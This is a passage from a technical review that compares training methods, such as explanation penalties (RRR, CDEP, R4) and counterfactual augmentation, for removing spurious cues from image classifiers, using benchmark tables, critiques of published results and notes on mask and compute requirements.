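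CFKD also had a teacher that nobody facing this problem would have, another network trained on data in which the cue was not correlated with the label. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that anyone with such data should train the classifier on it directly. RR-ClArC received correct cue labels for every image, but these contain less information than CFKD's nearly unbiased teacher.

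CFKD improved accuracy even at a correlation of 0, where the cue carried no information about the label. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* attributes some of the gain to knowledge about other, unknown confounders. The teacher may also have passed on what it had learned about the task from its additional data. RR-ClArC improved by a similar amount at this correlation after an extensive search for good settings, so part of its gain at other correlations may not come from removing the cue either.

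A human teacher also improved the network in a test on the red squares at a correlation of 0.6, as did an automatic teacher that used masks to check whether most of the change lay in the relevant region. A teacher that accepted images at random reduced the network's accuracy to chance. The improvement therefore depends on the teacher's feedback, which masks can provide, but this test used a much weaker correlation than 0.96.

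The earlier sweep by Bender and colleagues covered three cues in a larger set of 16,000 faces: a copyright tag, a change in brightness and a change in colour. At the strongest settings, ordinary training's accuracy at identifying blond people fell as low as 50% on an unconfounded test set, which is no better than guessing. CFKD improved accuracy for all three cues and approached its teacher's 91%. It needed up to 12 rounds when the cue always matched the label, and at most five otherwise. The experiment did not include RRR.

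The two later studies are not independent evidence for CFKD, because they share two researchers and both report the same CFKD scores on all four datasets at a correlation of 0.96.

The effect of a match rate also depends on dataset size. At a 98% match rate, 1,000 images contain 20 exceptions and 10,000 contain 200. When *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* increased the number of images at a fixed correlation of 0.96, ordinary training, RR-ClArC and DFR improved faster than CFKD but remained below it. With many thousands of images, generated exceptions might therefore have a smaller advantage at the same match rate.

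### Cues that are easier to learn

With the cue at 98%, ordinary training averaged 51% on both the red squares and the smiling faces, close to the 50% that a network using only the cue would average. The cue in the red-square images is the background, which covers most of the image, while the cue in the face images is a watermark in one corner. A network can therefore rely almost entirely on a small cue if it is easy enough to learn.

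In the blond-hair task, ordinary training averaged 72.7% at the same match rate. Delzer and Bender suggest that networks find it harder to use a person's sex as a shortcut because it involves many features, such as beards, make-up and the shape of the chin. But the real evidence, hair colour, is fairly simple and may also have been easier to learn, and the comparison can't separate these two explanations.

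Both methods raised average accuracy less when the cue was complex. RR-ClArC gained 1.8 points and CFKD 6.4 in the blond-hair task, compared with 17.4 and 28.3 on the smiling faces. One possible reason is that RR-ClArC penalises a single internal direction, which may represent a watermark well but capture only part of what distinguishes men from women. The confounder had also lowered accuracy less in the blond-hair task, so there was less to recover.

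Pretraining changes how much the same cue matters. On the tissue images at a correlation of 0.96, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch averaged 55.3%. A classifier built on UNI, a large network pretrained on pathology images, averaged 67.9% with fine-tuning and 70.6% without. CFKD added 23.4 points to the ResNet-18, but only 2.7 to UNI with fine-tuning and 4.6 without. The gain measured on a small network trained from scratch may therefore be much larger than the gain from the same method on a pretrained one.

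The image generator can also fail on certain cues. With an older generator, ACE, CFKD reached 79.4% on the faces, almost the same as with its usual generator, SCE. On the red squares, ACE left the score unchanged at 51.1%, while SCE raised it to 94.5%. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* reports that some generators are biased towards features that occupy few pixels. If ACE readily changes a watermark but rarely changes a whole background, the teacher rarely sees the images needed to correct the network.

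## Does combining the two approaches help?

When a cue fills half the image, the best penalty and the best augmentations each reach around 70% accuracy alone and 97% together. On skin lesions, plant leaves and ordinary photographs, combining them improves much less on the better of the two. Combining them brings no gain on the small grey square, where RRR alone recovers all the lost accuracy.

### RRR together with PGD-Ex or IBP-Ex

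Heo and colleagues combine the approaches by adding up their loss terms:

> total loss = prediction loss + α × loss on the altered image + λ × RRR penalty

PGD-Ex or IBP-Ex supplies the loss on the altered image, in which each masked pixel can change by up to κ. The RRR penalty applies only to the original image. Both terms use the same mask, so the combination needs no extra annotation.

The table gives worst-group accuracy from 2023, averaged over three runs. The network was fully connected for the digits and had four convolutional and three fully connected layers for the other two datasets. The groups are the ten digits, the three combinations of diagnosis and patch, and the two leaf labels.

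| Training method | Half-image digits | Skin lesions | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 46.2 ± 1.1 | 60.2 ± 7.4 | 68.2 ± 1.4 |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4 ± 0.3 | 64.4 ± 4.3 | 78.5 ± 0.3 |
| PGD-Ex with RRR | 95.8 ± 0.4 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 76.7 ± 2.8 |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6 ± 2.0 | 64.2 ± 1.2 | 73.8 ± 1.7 |
| IBP-Ex with RRR | 95.0 ± 0.6 | 65.2 ± 1.8 | 80.1 ± 0.3 |

On the digits, both combinations averaged 96.9%. Ross and colleagues' small network scored 96% on digits without any cue, so there can be little accuracy left to recover. RRR alone averaged either 72.5% or 64.1%, so the combinations improved on it by at least 24.4 points, far more than the 8.4-point uncertainty in its average.

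The skin-lesion gains could be due to chance. Adding RRR raised the worst-group accuracy of PGD-Ex by 3.1 ± 2.6 points and that of IBP-Ex by 1.0 ± 1.2. PGD-Ex with RRR correctly classified 69.6% of the unpatched benign lesions and 70.4% of the malignant ones, and Heo and colleagues take the small gap as a sign that the network depends less on patches. But the ordinary network would probably reach about 69% on both groups with a better threshold. RRR also made little difference when the experimenters filled the patches on benign images with an average colour. IBP-Ex then scored 82.5 ± 9.5% with RRR and 81.6 ± 16.5% without it.

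Heo and colleagues claim that the combined methods outperform their component methods on every dataset. On the plant leaves, this holds for IBP-Ex, which gained 6.3 ± 1.0 points when RRR was added, but PGD-Ex lost 1.8 ± 1.6 points. That loss could be due to chance, but the result is not evidence of a gain.

Another test added noise to the backgrounds of the leaf images. With the strongest noise, worst-group accuracy was 22.0% for ordinary training, 34.8% for RRR and 50.8% for PGD-Ex with RRR. The test did not include PGD-Ex without RRR, so the combination's advantage over RRR may come entirely from PGD-Ex's augmentation.

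Combining RRR and PGD-Ex gave a pretrained ResNet-18 a relative core sensitivity of 65.0 on six Salient-Imagenet classes, compared with 52.5 for RRR alone and 58.7 for PGD-Ex alone. Adding noise to the irrelevant region lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 90.2% with PGD-Ex alone, and from 94.6% to 93.8% with the combination. The test set has only about 150 images, so each percentage point is one or two images.

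### Why the two parts may complement each other

The gradient measurements on the half-image digits suggest that each method corrects a problem the other leaves. RRR almost removed the slope on the colour block but also flattened the slope on the digit. IBP-Ex kept the digit's slope large but left a slope of 6.7 on the block.

A slope of 6.7 matters because the block is large. Changing one colour channel by 0.1 in each of its 392 pixels moves the input a distance of about 2, which could shift the network's output by up to 13 if the slope stayed the same. At RRR's slope of 0.0023, the shift would be about 0.005. Heo and colleagues report that the combined network scored low on both the slope and the ratio, but do not give the values.

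PGD-Ex has to search hundreds of pixels for a harmful change and may miss the worst one, while RRR shrinks the slope in every masked direction at once. Augmentation trains the network at new cue values, which RRR alone does not cover. Combining the two therefore allows a weaker penalty, which flattens the network's response to the digit less.

The effect of λ fits this account. With κ fixed at 3, PGD-Ex with RRR gave these results on the half-image digits:

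| Penalty weight λ | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (PGD-Ex alone) | 67.6 ± 1.6 | 51.4 ± 0.3 |
| 0.0001 | 75.5 ± 0.9 | 57.2 ± 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 96.8 ± 0.8 | 94.2 ± 0.2 |
| 1 | 96.9 ± 0.3 | 95.8 ± 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 95.6 ± 1.0 | 93.0 ± 1.0 |
| 5 | 91.6 ± 0.9 | 87.6 ± 2.3 |

With the two approaches combined, accuracy stayed above 95% for λ from 0.1 to 1.5, but λ = 5 was too high. RRR alone did best with λ = 10 in the published comparison of settings.

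The altered images also have to differ enough from the originals. With λ fixed at 1, average accuracy depended on κ as follows:

| Largest pixel change κ | PGD-Ex alone | PGD-Ex with RRR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 16.5 ± 1.1 | 59.5 ± 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 19.1 ± 0.7 | 58.5 ± 7.9 |
| 1 | 62.5 ± 1.0 | 95.1 ± 2.0 |
| 2 | 74.6 ± 5.6 | 95.4 ± 1.8 |
| 3 | 67.6 ± 1.6 | 96.9 ± 0.3 |
| 4 | 71.9 ± 8.5 | 97.5 ± 0.2 |
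| 5 | 57.0 ± 3.1 | 93.8 ± 1.6 |

A κ of 0.0001 leaves the image practically unchanged, so 59.5% is roughly what RRR alone achieves with λ = 1. The jump between κ = 0.1 and κ = 1 shows that the augmentation adds something the penalty cannot.

### Other penalties in the same combination

CDEP alone averages only 14.5% accuracy on the half-image digits, but adding it to PGD-Ex gave an average of 84.8 ± 0.8% and 64.2 ± 1.6% on the worst digit. A penalty on integrated gradients, which averages 26.7% alone, gave an average of 80.5 ± 2.1% and 62.1 ± 6.8% on the worst digit when added to PGD-Ex. A penalty that fails alone can therefore still help once augmentation has weakened the cue, although adding RRR to PGD-Ex works much better than adding either of these.

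These gains may be overstated, because Heo and colleagues measure them from the 67.6% that PGD-Ex scored with κ = 3. Measured from PGD-Ex's best average, 74.6% with κ = 2, the CDEP gain shrinks from 17 points to 10.2 ± 3.3 and the integrated-gradients gain from 13 to 5.9 ± 3.5, so only the CDEP gain would still be convincing.

Combining the approaches did not help on the small vision transformer, where PGD-Ex averaged 64.6 ± 4.7% alone and 63.1 ± 2.6% with an added penalty on the attention maps. Nobody tried RRR on that network, so the failure may be due to penalizing attention maps rather than to the architecture.

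### A penalty with region replacement

A penalty can also be combined with region replacement. Friedrich and colleagues seem to have tried this with five penalties in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (2023), using the small convolutional network and the corner squares. They do not describe how they filled the squares, but probably used random values, as in the 2022 study. The accuracies below are for the decoy clothes, averaged over five runs:

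| Penalty | Penalty alone | Penalty with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 87.7 |
| RRR | 89.4 | 89.3 |
| RBR | 87.6 | 85.2 |
| RRR-G | 78.6 | 86.4 |
| CDEP | 76.7 | 86.1 |
| HINT | 58.2 | 87.3 |

No combination was more accurate than the better of its two methods used alone. Adding augmentation to the weak penalties raised their accuracy, but always to slightly below that of augmentation alone. On the decoy digits, the five combinations scored between 96.7% and 99.1%, again no higher than the better method alone.

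The test could show little benefit from combining the approaches, because RRR alone already recovers all the accuracy lost to the squares. Combining region replacement with RRR on the half-image digits would be a much better test, because RRR alone falls far short there. Combining a cue swap with RRR would be another. Neither Heo and colleagues nor Friedrich and colleagues tested either combination.

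### Several penalties without augmentation

Friedrich and colleagues were mainly interested in penalising several explanations at once:

> total loss = prediction loss + λ₁ × first explanation loss + λ₂ × second explanation loss + …

They reasoned that every explanation method has blind spots that another might cover. The first two columns below give the percentage of masked pixels that each explanation marks as active on the decoy digits (lower is better). The last two give test accuracy.

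| Penalties | Grad-CAM | LIME | Digits | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 13.3 | 32.1 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| RRR-G | 1.5 | 33.3 | 97.4 | 78.6 |
| RRR and RRR-G | 3.1 | 29.6 | 98.1 | 86.9 |
| RRR and RBR | 11.8 | 31.0 | 98.9 | 89.5 |
| RRR, RRR-G and RBR | 3.5 | 27.9 | 98.3 | 88.4 |

Combining penalties made the maps cleaner, even the LIME maps, which none of the penalties trains on, but it did not generally make the network more accurate. Adding RRR-G to RRR lowered accuracy on the clothing images by 2.5 points, probably because the Grad-CAM map is so coarse. RRR-G and CDEP, two weak penalties, did slightly better together (81.2%) than separately (78.6% and 76.7%).

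A second penalty is unlikely to have the effect that augmentation had on the half-image digits because, like the first, it is computed only on the original training images.

### Noise and a gradient penalty on ImageNet

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) ran the largest test of a combination, covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes, in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*. They expanded Salient-Imagenet to more than a million training images. Crowd workers first judged whether individual neurons in a trained network responded to the object itself or to something else in the picture, and the masks were then made from those neurons' activation maps.

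One experiment compared three ways of training a ResNet-50: with region noise on everything outside the object, with a gradient penalty on the same region, and with both. The noise alone made the network overfit to noisy images and do worse on clean ones, so the noise was left out of randomly chosen batches. Unlike RRR, the penalty used the gradient of the prediction loss, which is close to zero whenever the network is confidently right, so it may have had little effect on images the network had learned well.

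In the table, "core accuracy" is accuracy with noise outside the object, and "spurious accuracy" is accuracy with noise on the object. A network that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy. The figures are averages over four runs.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.4 ± 0.7 | 52.0 ± 2.0 | 12.1 ± 1.8 |
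| Region noise | 73.7 ± 0.7 | 59.2 ± 6.4 | 11.5 ± 5.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1 ± 0.1 | 54.4 ± 1.7 | 12.4 ± 2.4 |
| Both | 75.0 ± 0.2 | 63.9 ± 2.9 | 9.0 ± 3.0 |

Combining region noise with the explanation penalty raised core accuracy by 11.8 ± 1.8 points over ordinary training, a reliable gain. The combination also scored 4.6 ± 3.5 points higher than region noise alone, but that difference is not reliable. Used separately, noise added 7.2 points and the penalty added 2.4, for a total of 9.6. The combined gain exceeds that total by 2.3 ± 3.7 points, so there is no sign that the two methods strengthened each other as they did on the half-image digits.

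The test also favours the networks trained with noise, because it uses the same kind of noise in the same part of the image. Such a network could become better at classifying images with noisy backgrounds and still rely on the background when it is clean. Relative core sensitivity, which rose from 0.62 to 0.76 with both methods, does not solve this problem, because it corrects for a network's general resistance to noise, while this training increases resistance only outside the object. Swapping the backgrounds would be a fairer test.

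### Pairs of images with different labels

In the combinations above, the altered image keeps its label. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, instead use pairs in which a small edit changes the label, such as a photograph before and after an editing program has removed a person. They train on both images and add a penalty based on the difference between them:

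> explanation loss = 1 − cosine of the angle between the network's gradient and the difference between the two images

Suppose the network scores "person" from two features, one for people and one for tables. The edit removes the person and leaves the table, so the images differ only in the first feature and the target direction is (1, 0). If the network's slopes are 0.6 for people and 0.8 for tables, the cosine between the slopes and the target direction is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. The loss reaches zero only when the slope for tables is zero.

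The cosine ignores the size of the slopes, so halving both would leave the loss at 0.4. Unlike with RRR, the network cannot reduce this penalty by flattening its response to everything. The penalty also doesn't need a mask, because the difference between the images shows what should matter.

Teney and colleagues tested the method on COCO photographs, which contain objects from 80 classes that often appear together. Their small network used 2,048 features that a larger pretrained network had extracted from each image. The scores are mean average precision, which measures how well the network ranks the images that contain each object. "New combinations" are edited images whose combination of objects never appeared in training.

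| Training method | Original images | Edited images | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 71.8 | 58.1 | 54.8 |
| With edited images | 72.1 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| With edited images and gradient penalty | 72.9 | 65.2 | 57.7 |
| Same penalty, random pairs | 71.8 | 63.9 | 56.1 |

Augmentation brought most of the improvement on the edited images, and the penalty added 1.2 points. On the new combinations, the penalty added 1.7 points, more than the 1.2 from augmentation. The same penalty did nothing in a control that paired images at random, which shows that the extra gain depends on matching each image with its own edited version. However, the published scores have no error estimates.

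The results were mixed on a task of answering questions about images. With the stronger of two base models, the penalty raised overall test accuracy from 46.0% to 46.8%, but the whole gain came from yes-or-no questions. Teney and colleagues warn that scores on those questions vary widely and that random answers can score well. On the remaining questions, excluding counting, accuracy fell from 46.0% to 45.9%. The penalty helped more consistently on two text tasks, where it added 2.5 and 3.4 points on edited examples.

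### R4: penalising explanations of altered images

The newest combination merges the two approaches into a single term. R4, short for "robustly right for the right reasons", changes the masked pixels as augmentation does, but then penalises the explanation of the altered image and does not train on its label. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, define it as

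> total loss = prediction loss + λ × largest size of (mask × input gradient) over all changes to the masked pixels of at most ε

R4 addresses the staircase-shaped response that RRR can miss. If R4 can change each pixel of the grey square by up to 12.5 levels, half the distance between neighbouring shades, it covers every shade in between.

Finding the exact maximum is too hard for a neural network, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations:

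- Rand-R4 tries a number of random changes and keeps the worst.
- Adv-R4 searches for a harmful change step by step, like PGD-Ex, but looks for the largest effect on the gradient instead of the prediction.
- Cert-R4 uses interval bound propagation to calculate a range that must contain every possible slope.

The formulas printed for all three measure how much the gradient changes rather than how large it is. Taken literally, they would not penalize a linear classifier that relied entirely on the cue, because its gradient is the same everywhere. The version for text uses the largest gradient, so the image formulas may be incomplete.

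Ghitu and colleagues also prove that a limit δ on the masked slopes restricts how much a change to the cue can alter the output. The proof wrongly assumes that a limit on the slope also limits how fast the slope changes. The slope of sin(100x)/100 never exceeds 1, for example, but it can change at a rate of 100. A simpler argument repairs the result. If the slope never exceeds δ anywhere in the allowed region, a move of length ε can change the output by at most δ × ε. However, IBP-Ex directly limits the change in output over the same region, so the case that R4 works better rests on its experiments rather than on this result.

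The table gives worst-group accuracy on four image datasets. Decoy DERM consists of small skin-lesion images with a coloured patch added in one corner. The patch's colour matches the class in training but is random at test. All the networks are small and had no pretraining.

| Training method | Decoy MNIST, corner square | Decoy DERM | Skin lesions (ISIC) | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.4 ± 1.7 | 48.4 ± 0.0 | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 52.5 ± 10.0 |
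| RRR | 85.4 ± 5.9 | 68.3 ± 8.8 | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 64.8 ± 20.6 |
| IBP-Ex | 83.7 ± 4.2 | 67.5 ± 9.6 | 69.6 ± 11.7 | 72.4 ± 21.2 |
| IBP-Ex with RRR | 88.1 ± 1.9 | 70.1 ± 5.6 | 70.9 ± 2.1 | 76.0 ± 5.1 |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9 ± 1.4 | 69.5 ± 0.4 | 78.2 ± 4.5 | 66.5 ± 29.2 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 ± 1.2 | 70.5 ± 1.3 | 66.7 ± 1.9 | 79.2 ± 5.7 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 ± 0.4 | 78.1 ± 4.9 | 71.5 ± 9.2 | 82.3 ± 1.1 |

Cert-R4 has the highest score on three of the four datasets. Its clearest lead is on decoy MNIST, where its average accuracy was also higher, at 97.0% compared with 93.1% for IBP-Ex with RRR. It beat that combination's average accuracy by about eight points on Decoy DERM and six points on the leaves. On the real skin lesions, its worst-group lead over the combination is far smaller than the variation between runs. Rand-R4 did best on the skin lesions but was no better than RRR on the leaves, so a developer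 would need to know in advance which version suits the data.

RRR's average of 92.2% on decoy MNIST is surprisingly low, since Ross and colleagues reached about 96% with a similar network in 2017. Better tuning of RRR might have narrowed R4's lead. IBP-Ex with RRR also scored differently in the two studies that tested it. On the worst skin-lesion group, it scored 65.2% in 2023 and 70.9% in 2025, and on the leaves it scored 80.1% in 2023 and 76.0% in 2025. Those differences are about as large as the gains Ghitu and colleagues report for R4 on these datasets.

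Adv-R4 gave good results on two larger pretrained networks, though no Cert-R4 scores are reported for either. With a ResNet-18 on six Salient-Imagenet classes, Adv-R4 reached a relative core sensitivity of 68.5, compared with 51.6 for RRR, and matched the 99.1% accuracy of ordinary training. On film reviews with a misleading name added to each, Adv-R4 raised the average accuracy of BERT, a language model, to 86.8%, compared with 71.4% for RRR.

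To check whether R4 suppresses the cue and spares the real evidence, Ghitu and colleagues calculated how much the slopes could vary when the pixels changed. On decoy MNIST, the range for the masked pixels was 0.54 times the range for the others with IBP-Ex and RRR combined, but only 0.02 times with Cert-R4. On the leaf photographs, the ratio was about 0.9 with both methods, although Cert-R4 was more accurate. The results therefore support the proposed mechanism well on the artificial squares, but the mechanism does not explain the gain in accuracy on real photographs.

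Cert-R4 also depends heavily on the network's design. Its accuracy dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues added or removed layers, while Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 kept their accuracy better than RRR and IBP-Ex did. Like IBP-Ex, Cert-R4 probably suits only small networks, so its lead here may not extend to deep ones.

Ghitu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2023 study, compared R4 with IBP-Ex combined with RRR, but not with PGD-Ex combined with RRR, the strongest earlier combination. They also used the small corner square rather than the half-image block, which is the only benchmark where combining the approaches has made a dramatic difference.

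## How many masks, how much tuning and how much computing does each approach need?

On the decoy images, RRR works with fewer masks than counterfactual augmentation, and the masks can be less complete. Augmentation by simple region replacement trains faster and has no penalty weight to tune. Most of this evidence comes from further tests that Friedrich and colleagues ran in 2022 with their small convolutional network on the images with grey corner squares.

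### Masks that cover only half the cue

Friedrich and colleagues repeated their main experiment with two kinds of faulty mask. Incomplete masks cover half of each grey square. Meaningless masks cover a 5×3 block in the middle of the top or bottom edge, away from the square and the object. The table gives the change in test accuracy from ordinary training, in percentage points, averaged over five runs:

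| Training method | Digits, full mask | Digits, half mask | Digits, meaningless mask | Clothes, full mask | Clothes, half mask | Clothes, meaningless mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |
| RRR-G | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| RBR | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
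| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |

With half of the square masked, RRR kept 98% of its gain on the digits and 78% on the clothes, while augmentation kept 34% and 12%. The two methods were within two points of each other with full masks, but RRR led by 13 points on the digits and 21 on the clothes with half masks.

In Friedrich and colleagues' results, RRR-G lost half of its gain on the digits with half masks, and RBR lost almost half of its gain on the clothes. These losses don't support their claim that half masks are nearly as good as full ones for all the penalties. HINT gained 21 points on the clothes with half masks and nothing with full ones. Full masks should not do worse than half masks, so this difference probably comes from unstable training.

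Incomplete masks hurt augmentation because a half-overwritten square still shows the original shade beside the correct label. RRR's tolerance of them may depend on the type of network. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole square, so it can't easily ignore the shade in two rows of pixels while using it in the next two. A fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel, so it might still use the eight pixels that a half mask leaves uncovered. Friedrich and colleagues did not test such a network, and Heo and colleagues left incomplete masks to future work.

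A developer who uses augmentation can guard against gaps by making the masks larger than necessary. Overwriting a few extra pixels does little harm because the original image stays in the training set. An oversized mask is riskier with a penalty because the penalty would discourage the network from using real evidence. The tests did not include oversized masks.

### Masks in the wrong place

A meaningless mask contains no information about the cue, so it should leave accuracy unchanged. With RRR and augmentation, the changes in accuracy were small enough that they could have been due to chance. Their gains with correct masks therefore depend on what the masks mark.

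CDEP fails this check, since moving the mask to the correct place added only 0.4 points on the digits and 6.2 ± 2.4 on the clothes. Friedrich and colleagues also tried empty masks, which mark no pixels. CDEP's average accuracy still rose by 3.5 points on the digits and 6.0 on the clothes, but the runs varied too much to rule out chance.

The 97.2% that Rieger and colleagues reported on decoy MNIST in 2020 is therefore not good evidence that CDEP makes a network ignore the region a person has marked. CDEP's small gain on the skin lesions, and its larger gain when combined with PGD-Ex, would need the same check before anyone could credit them to the masks. The ColorMNIST result is less affected because its penalty used randomly chosen pixels by design.

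CDEP may instead weaken the network's responses in general, including its response to the square. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, show that penalties meant to remove shortcuts can also suppress causal features. Such suppression would fit CDEP's low accuracy on the clothing images it was trained on.

RRR-G also gained 7.9 points, about four times the uncertainty, on the clothes images with meaningless masks. Up to two fifths of its gain on those images with meaningful masks may therefore have little to do with where the mask is.

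RBR's large losses in accuracy seem to come from failed training runs rather than from the masks. Its accuracy on the digits averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of almost 40 points. Two runs stuck at chance (10%) and three at 88% would give roughly these figures. On the clothes, four stuck runs and one at 65% would match the average of 21%. Friedrich and colleagues report that RBR was one of the methods whose training sometimes collapsed in this way.

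### How few masks are enough?

When Friedrich and colleagues kept only a random subset of the 60,000 masks, RRR needed a few dozen masks to correct the network, while augmentation needed many more.

With 50 masks and batches of 256 images, about four batches in five contain no mask, so RRR's penalty is zero for most of training. A few masks can still be enough because the network uses the same weights for every image. If training reduces the network's response to the square in some images, the response usually falls in the others too. A higher λ can also partly make up for having fewer masks.

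Fifty altered copies among 60,000 originals have much less effect, because a network that uses only the square would still classify about 99.9% of the images correctly. But augmentation might need fewer masks than this test suggests, because Friedrich and colleagues' standard procedure makes one copy per mask. A developer could make many copies with different shades or give the copies more weight in the loss.

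Two more studies found that a penalty can work with few annotations. The Bayesian network trained on digits with four squares recovered most of its accuracy with feedback on 189 images, and Rao and colleagues needed only a few bounding boxes on Waterbirds. Neither study measured how many annotations augmentation would have needed.

### Correcting a network that already uses the cue

Developers often discover a confounder only after training, when starting again may be expensive. To simulate this, Friedrich and colleagues first trained a network normally on the confounded images. They then switched on a penalty or added the altered copies and continued training. All the methods except CDEP and RBR corrected the network.

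A confounded network has a near-zero prediction loss, but its explanation loss can be large. Friedrich and colleagues had trouble training networks when the two losses were far apart, particularly in this test. CDEP and RBR also used by far the highest values of λ, which may be why they failed.

RRR has an advantage here because its sum of log-probabilities keeps the penalty large even when the network is confident. This made little difference in Ross and colleagues' experiments, where the penalty was applied from the start of training, but it could matter more in a network that has already learned the cue.

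Augmentation has no such difficulty, because the altered copies immediately make the ordinary prediction loss large again.

### Tuning the penalty weight

The table gives the value of λ that Friedrich and colleagues chose for each method, and the time for 50 passes through the digits on an Nvidia Tesla T4 graphics processor:

| Training method | λ, digits | λ, clothes | Training time, digits | Multiple of ordinary training |
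|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | – | 96 s | 1.0 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | – | – | 178 s | 1.9 |
| HINT | 1,000 | 0.1 | 286 s | 3.0 |
| RRR-G | 1 | 1 | 291 s | 3.0 |
| CDEP | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 451 s | 4.7 |
| RRR | 10 | 100 | 492 s | 5.1 |
| RBR | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,009 s | 10.5 |

Among the methods that penalise the cue, λ ranges from 1 for RRR-G to 1,000,000 for CDEP. The explanation losses are on different scales, so these values don't show how strong the penalties are relative to each other. CDEP and RBR need a high λ because their explanation losses are very small when λ is 1. A developer therefore can't reuse a good value of λ from one penalty for another.

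A high λ also magnifies the differences between batches, which makes training less stable. RBR, HINT and CDEP were especially likely to collapse to random guessing. RRR-G and HINT worked with a lower λ but became unstable when it was raised. Friedrich and colleagues reduced these failures by capping the explanation loss, mainly for RBR and RRR-G, but the cap is another setting to choose. RRR was the most stable across the range of λ. All these values come from a search on the test images, which most developers could not repeat.

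Searching for λ can take more computing time than the penalty itself. A search over nine powers of ten with five runs each requires 45 runs of RRR, or about six hours at the speed in the table, while five runs of augmentation take 15 minutes.

More elaborate forms of augmentation also need tuning. For PGD-Ex, Heo and colleagues tried maximum pixel changes from 0.03 to 5. On the skin lesions, results were stable with seven search steps, but worst-group accuracy became unstable with 25. On the plant leaves, neither setting made much difference. For RRR, they tried four values of λ and four of weight decay, which gives up to 16 combinations. When they combined IBP-Ex with RRR, they set λ to 1 on every dataset.

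### Training time and memory

Region replacement takes about twice as long as ordinary training because it doubles the number of images. RRR takes longer because it differentiates a gradient. RBR's influence term adds still more computation, and Friedrich and colleagues consider RBR infeasible for larger image datasets.

Heo and colleagues measured training time on the skin lesions with a different small network and an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti:

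| Training method | Multiple of ordinary training |
|---|---|
| IBP-Ex | 2.2 |
| RRR | 2.3 |
| IBP-Ex with RRR | 3.5 |
| PGD-Ex | 4.9 |
| PGD-Ex with RRR | 7.0 |

Augmentation does not always need less computing than a penalty. PGD-Ex is slow because it makes seven forward and backward passes through the network to find each altered image. Heo and colleagues write that IBP-Ex cuts PGD-Ex's running time tenfold, but in their table IBP-Ex is only 2.2 times as fast.

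RRR takes 5.1 times as long as ordinary training in one study and 2.3 times as long in the other, so these multiples depend heavily on the network, the hardware and the code. The differences hardly matter for a network that trains in two minutes, but if ordinary training took a week, region replacement would take about two weeks and RRR between two and five.

Using fewer masks would narrow the gap, because fifty altered copies add almost nothing to the training time and a program could skip RRR's extra calculation on batches that have no masks.

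Memory can be a tighter limit than time. CDEP needed the most GPU memory of the methods Friedrich and colleagues compared. RRR-G and HINT needed little, which makes them more practical for deep networks.

A recent change to the calculation further reduces the computing that Grad-CAM penalties need. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *CAMAL* that programs often compute each image's heatmap with a separate backward pass. Their method adds up the class scores of the whole batch and makes a single pass, so a batch of 256 images needs one extra pass instead of 256. The heatmaps stay the same as long as the layers between the heatmap and the output don't mix information from different images.

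### Masks made by segmentation models

A segmentation model outlines the objects in an image, and recent ones can find an object from its name. Such models could supply masks for both approaches without anyone drawing them by hand. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) compares masks from one such system, GroundedSAM, with existing masks for 12,419 ImageNet photographs. The average overlap was 0.93, where overlap is the area the two masks share divided by the total area they cover.

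An average overlap of 0.93 could mean that each mask misses a small part of its object. For example, a mask that lies entirely inside a 10,000-pixel object would miss 700 pixels. The same average could come from perfect masks on 93% of the images and useless ones on the rest. The tests with faulty masks suggest that these errors would have different effects. Small gaps would probably harm augmentation more than RRR. RRR might also cope if a minority of masks were missing, since it needs only a few dozen good ones.

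Hundal and colleagues used segmentation masks in a penalty that raises the Grad-CAM heatmap inside the object and lowers it outside. They compared this penalty with guidance from CLIP, the image-caption model that also supplies the masks in GALS. On photographs of pets, the heatmaps of a ResNet-18 overlapped the true masks by 67.1% with segmentation masks and 2.5% with CLIP guidance. On breast ultrasound images, the figures were 33.8% and 2.2%. However, the penalty trains the same heatmaps that this test measures, so a high overlap doesn't prove that the network ignores the background. Hundal and colleagues did not compare their penalty with counterfactual augmentation.

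General-purpose masks may also miss regions that matter for a particular task. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) compares masks from Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) with masks from a network trained for the classification task. When everything outside each mask was blurred, all the classifiers were more accurate with the task-trained masks. But a mask could also score well on this measure by leaving a confounder visible, since the confounder makes classification easier if it still matches the label in the test images.

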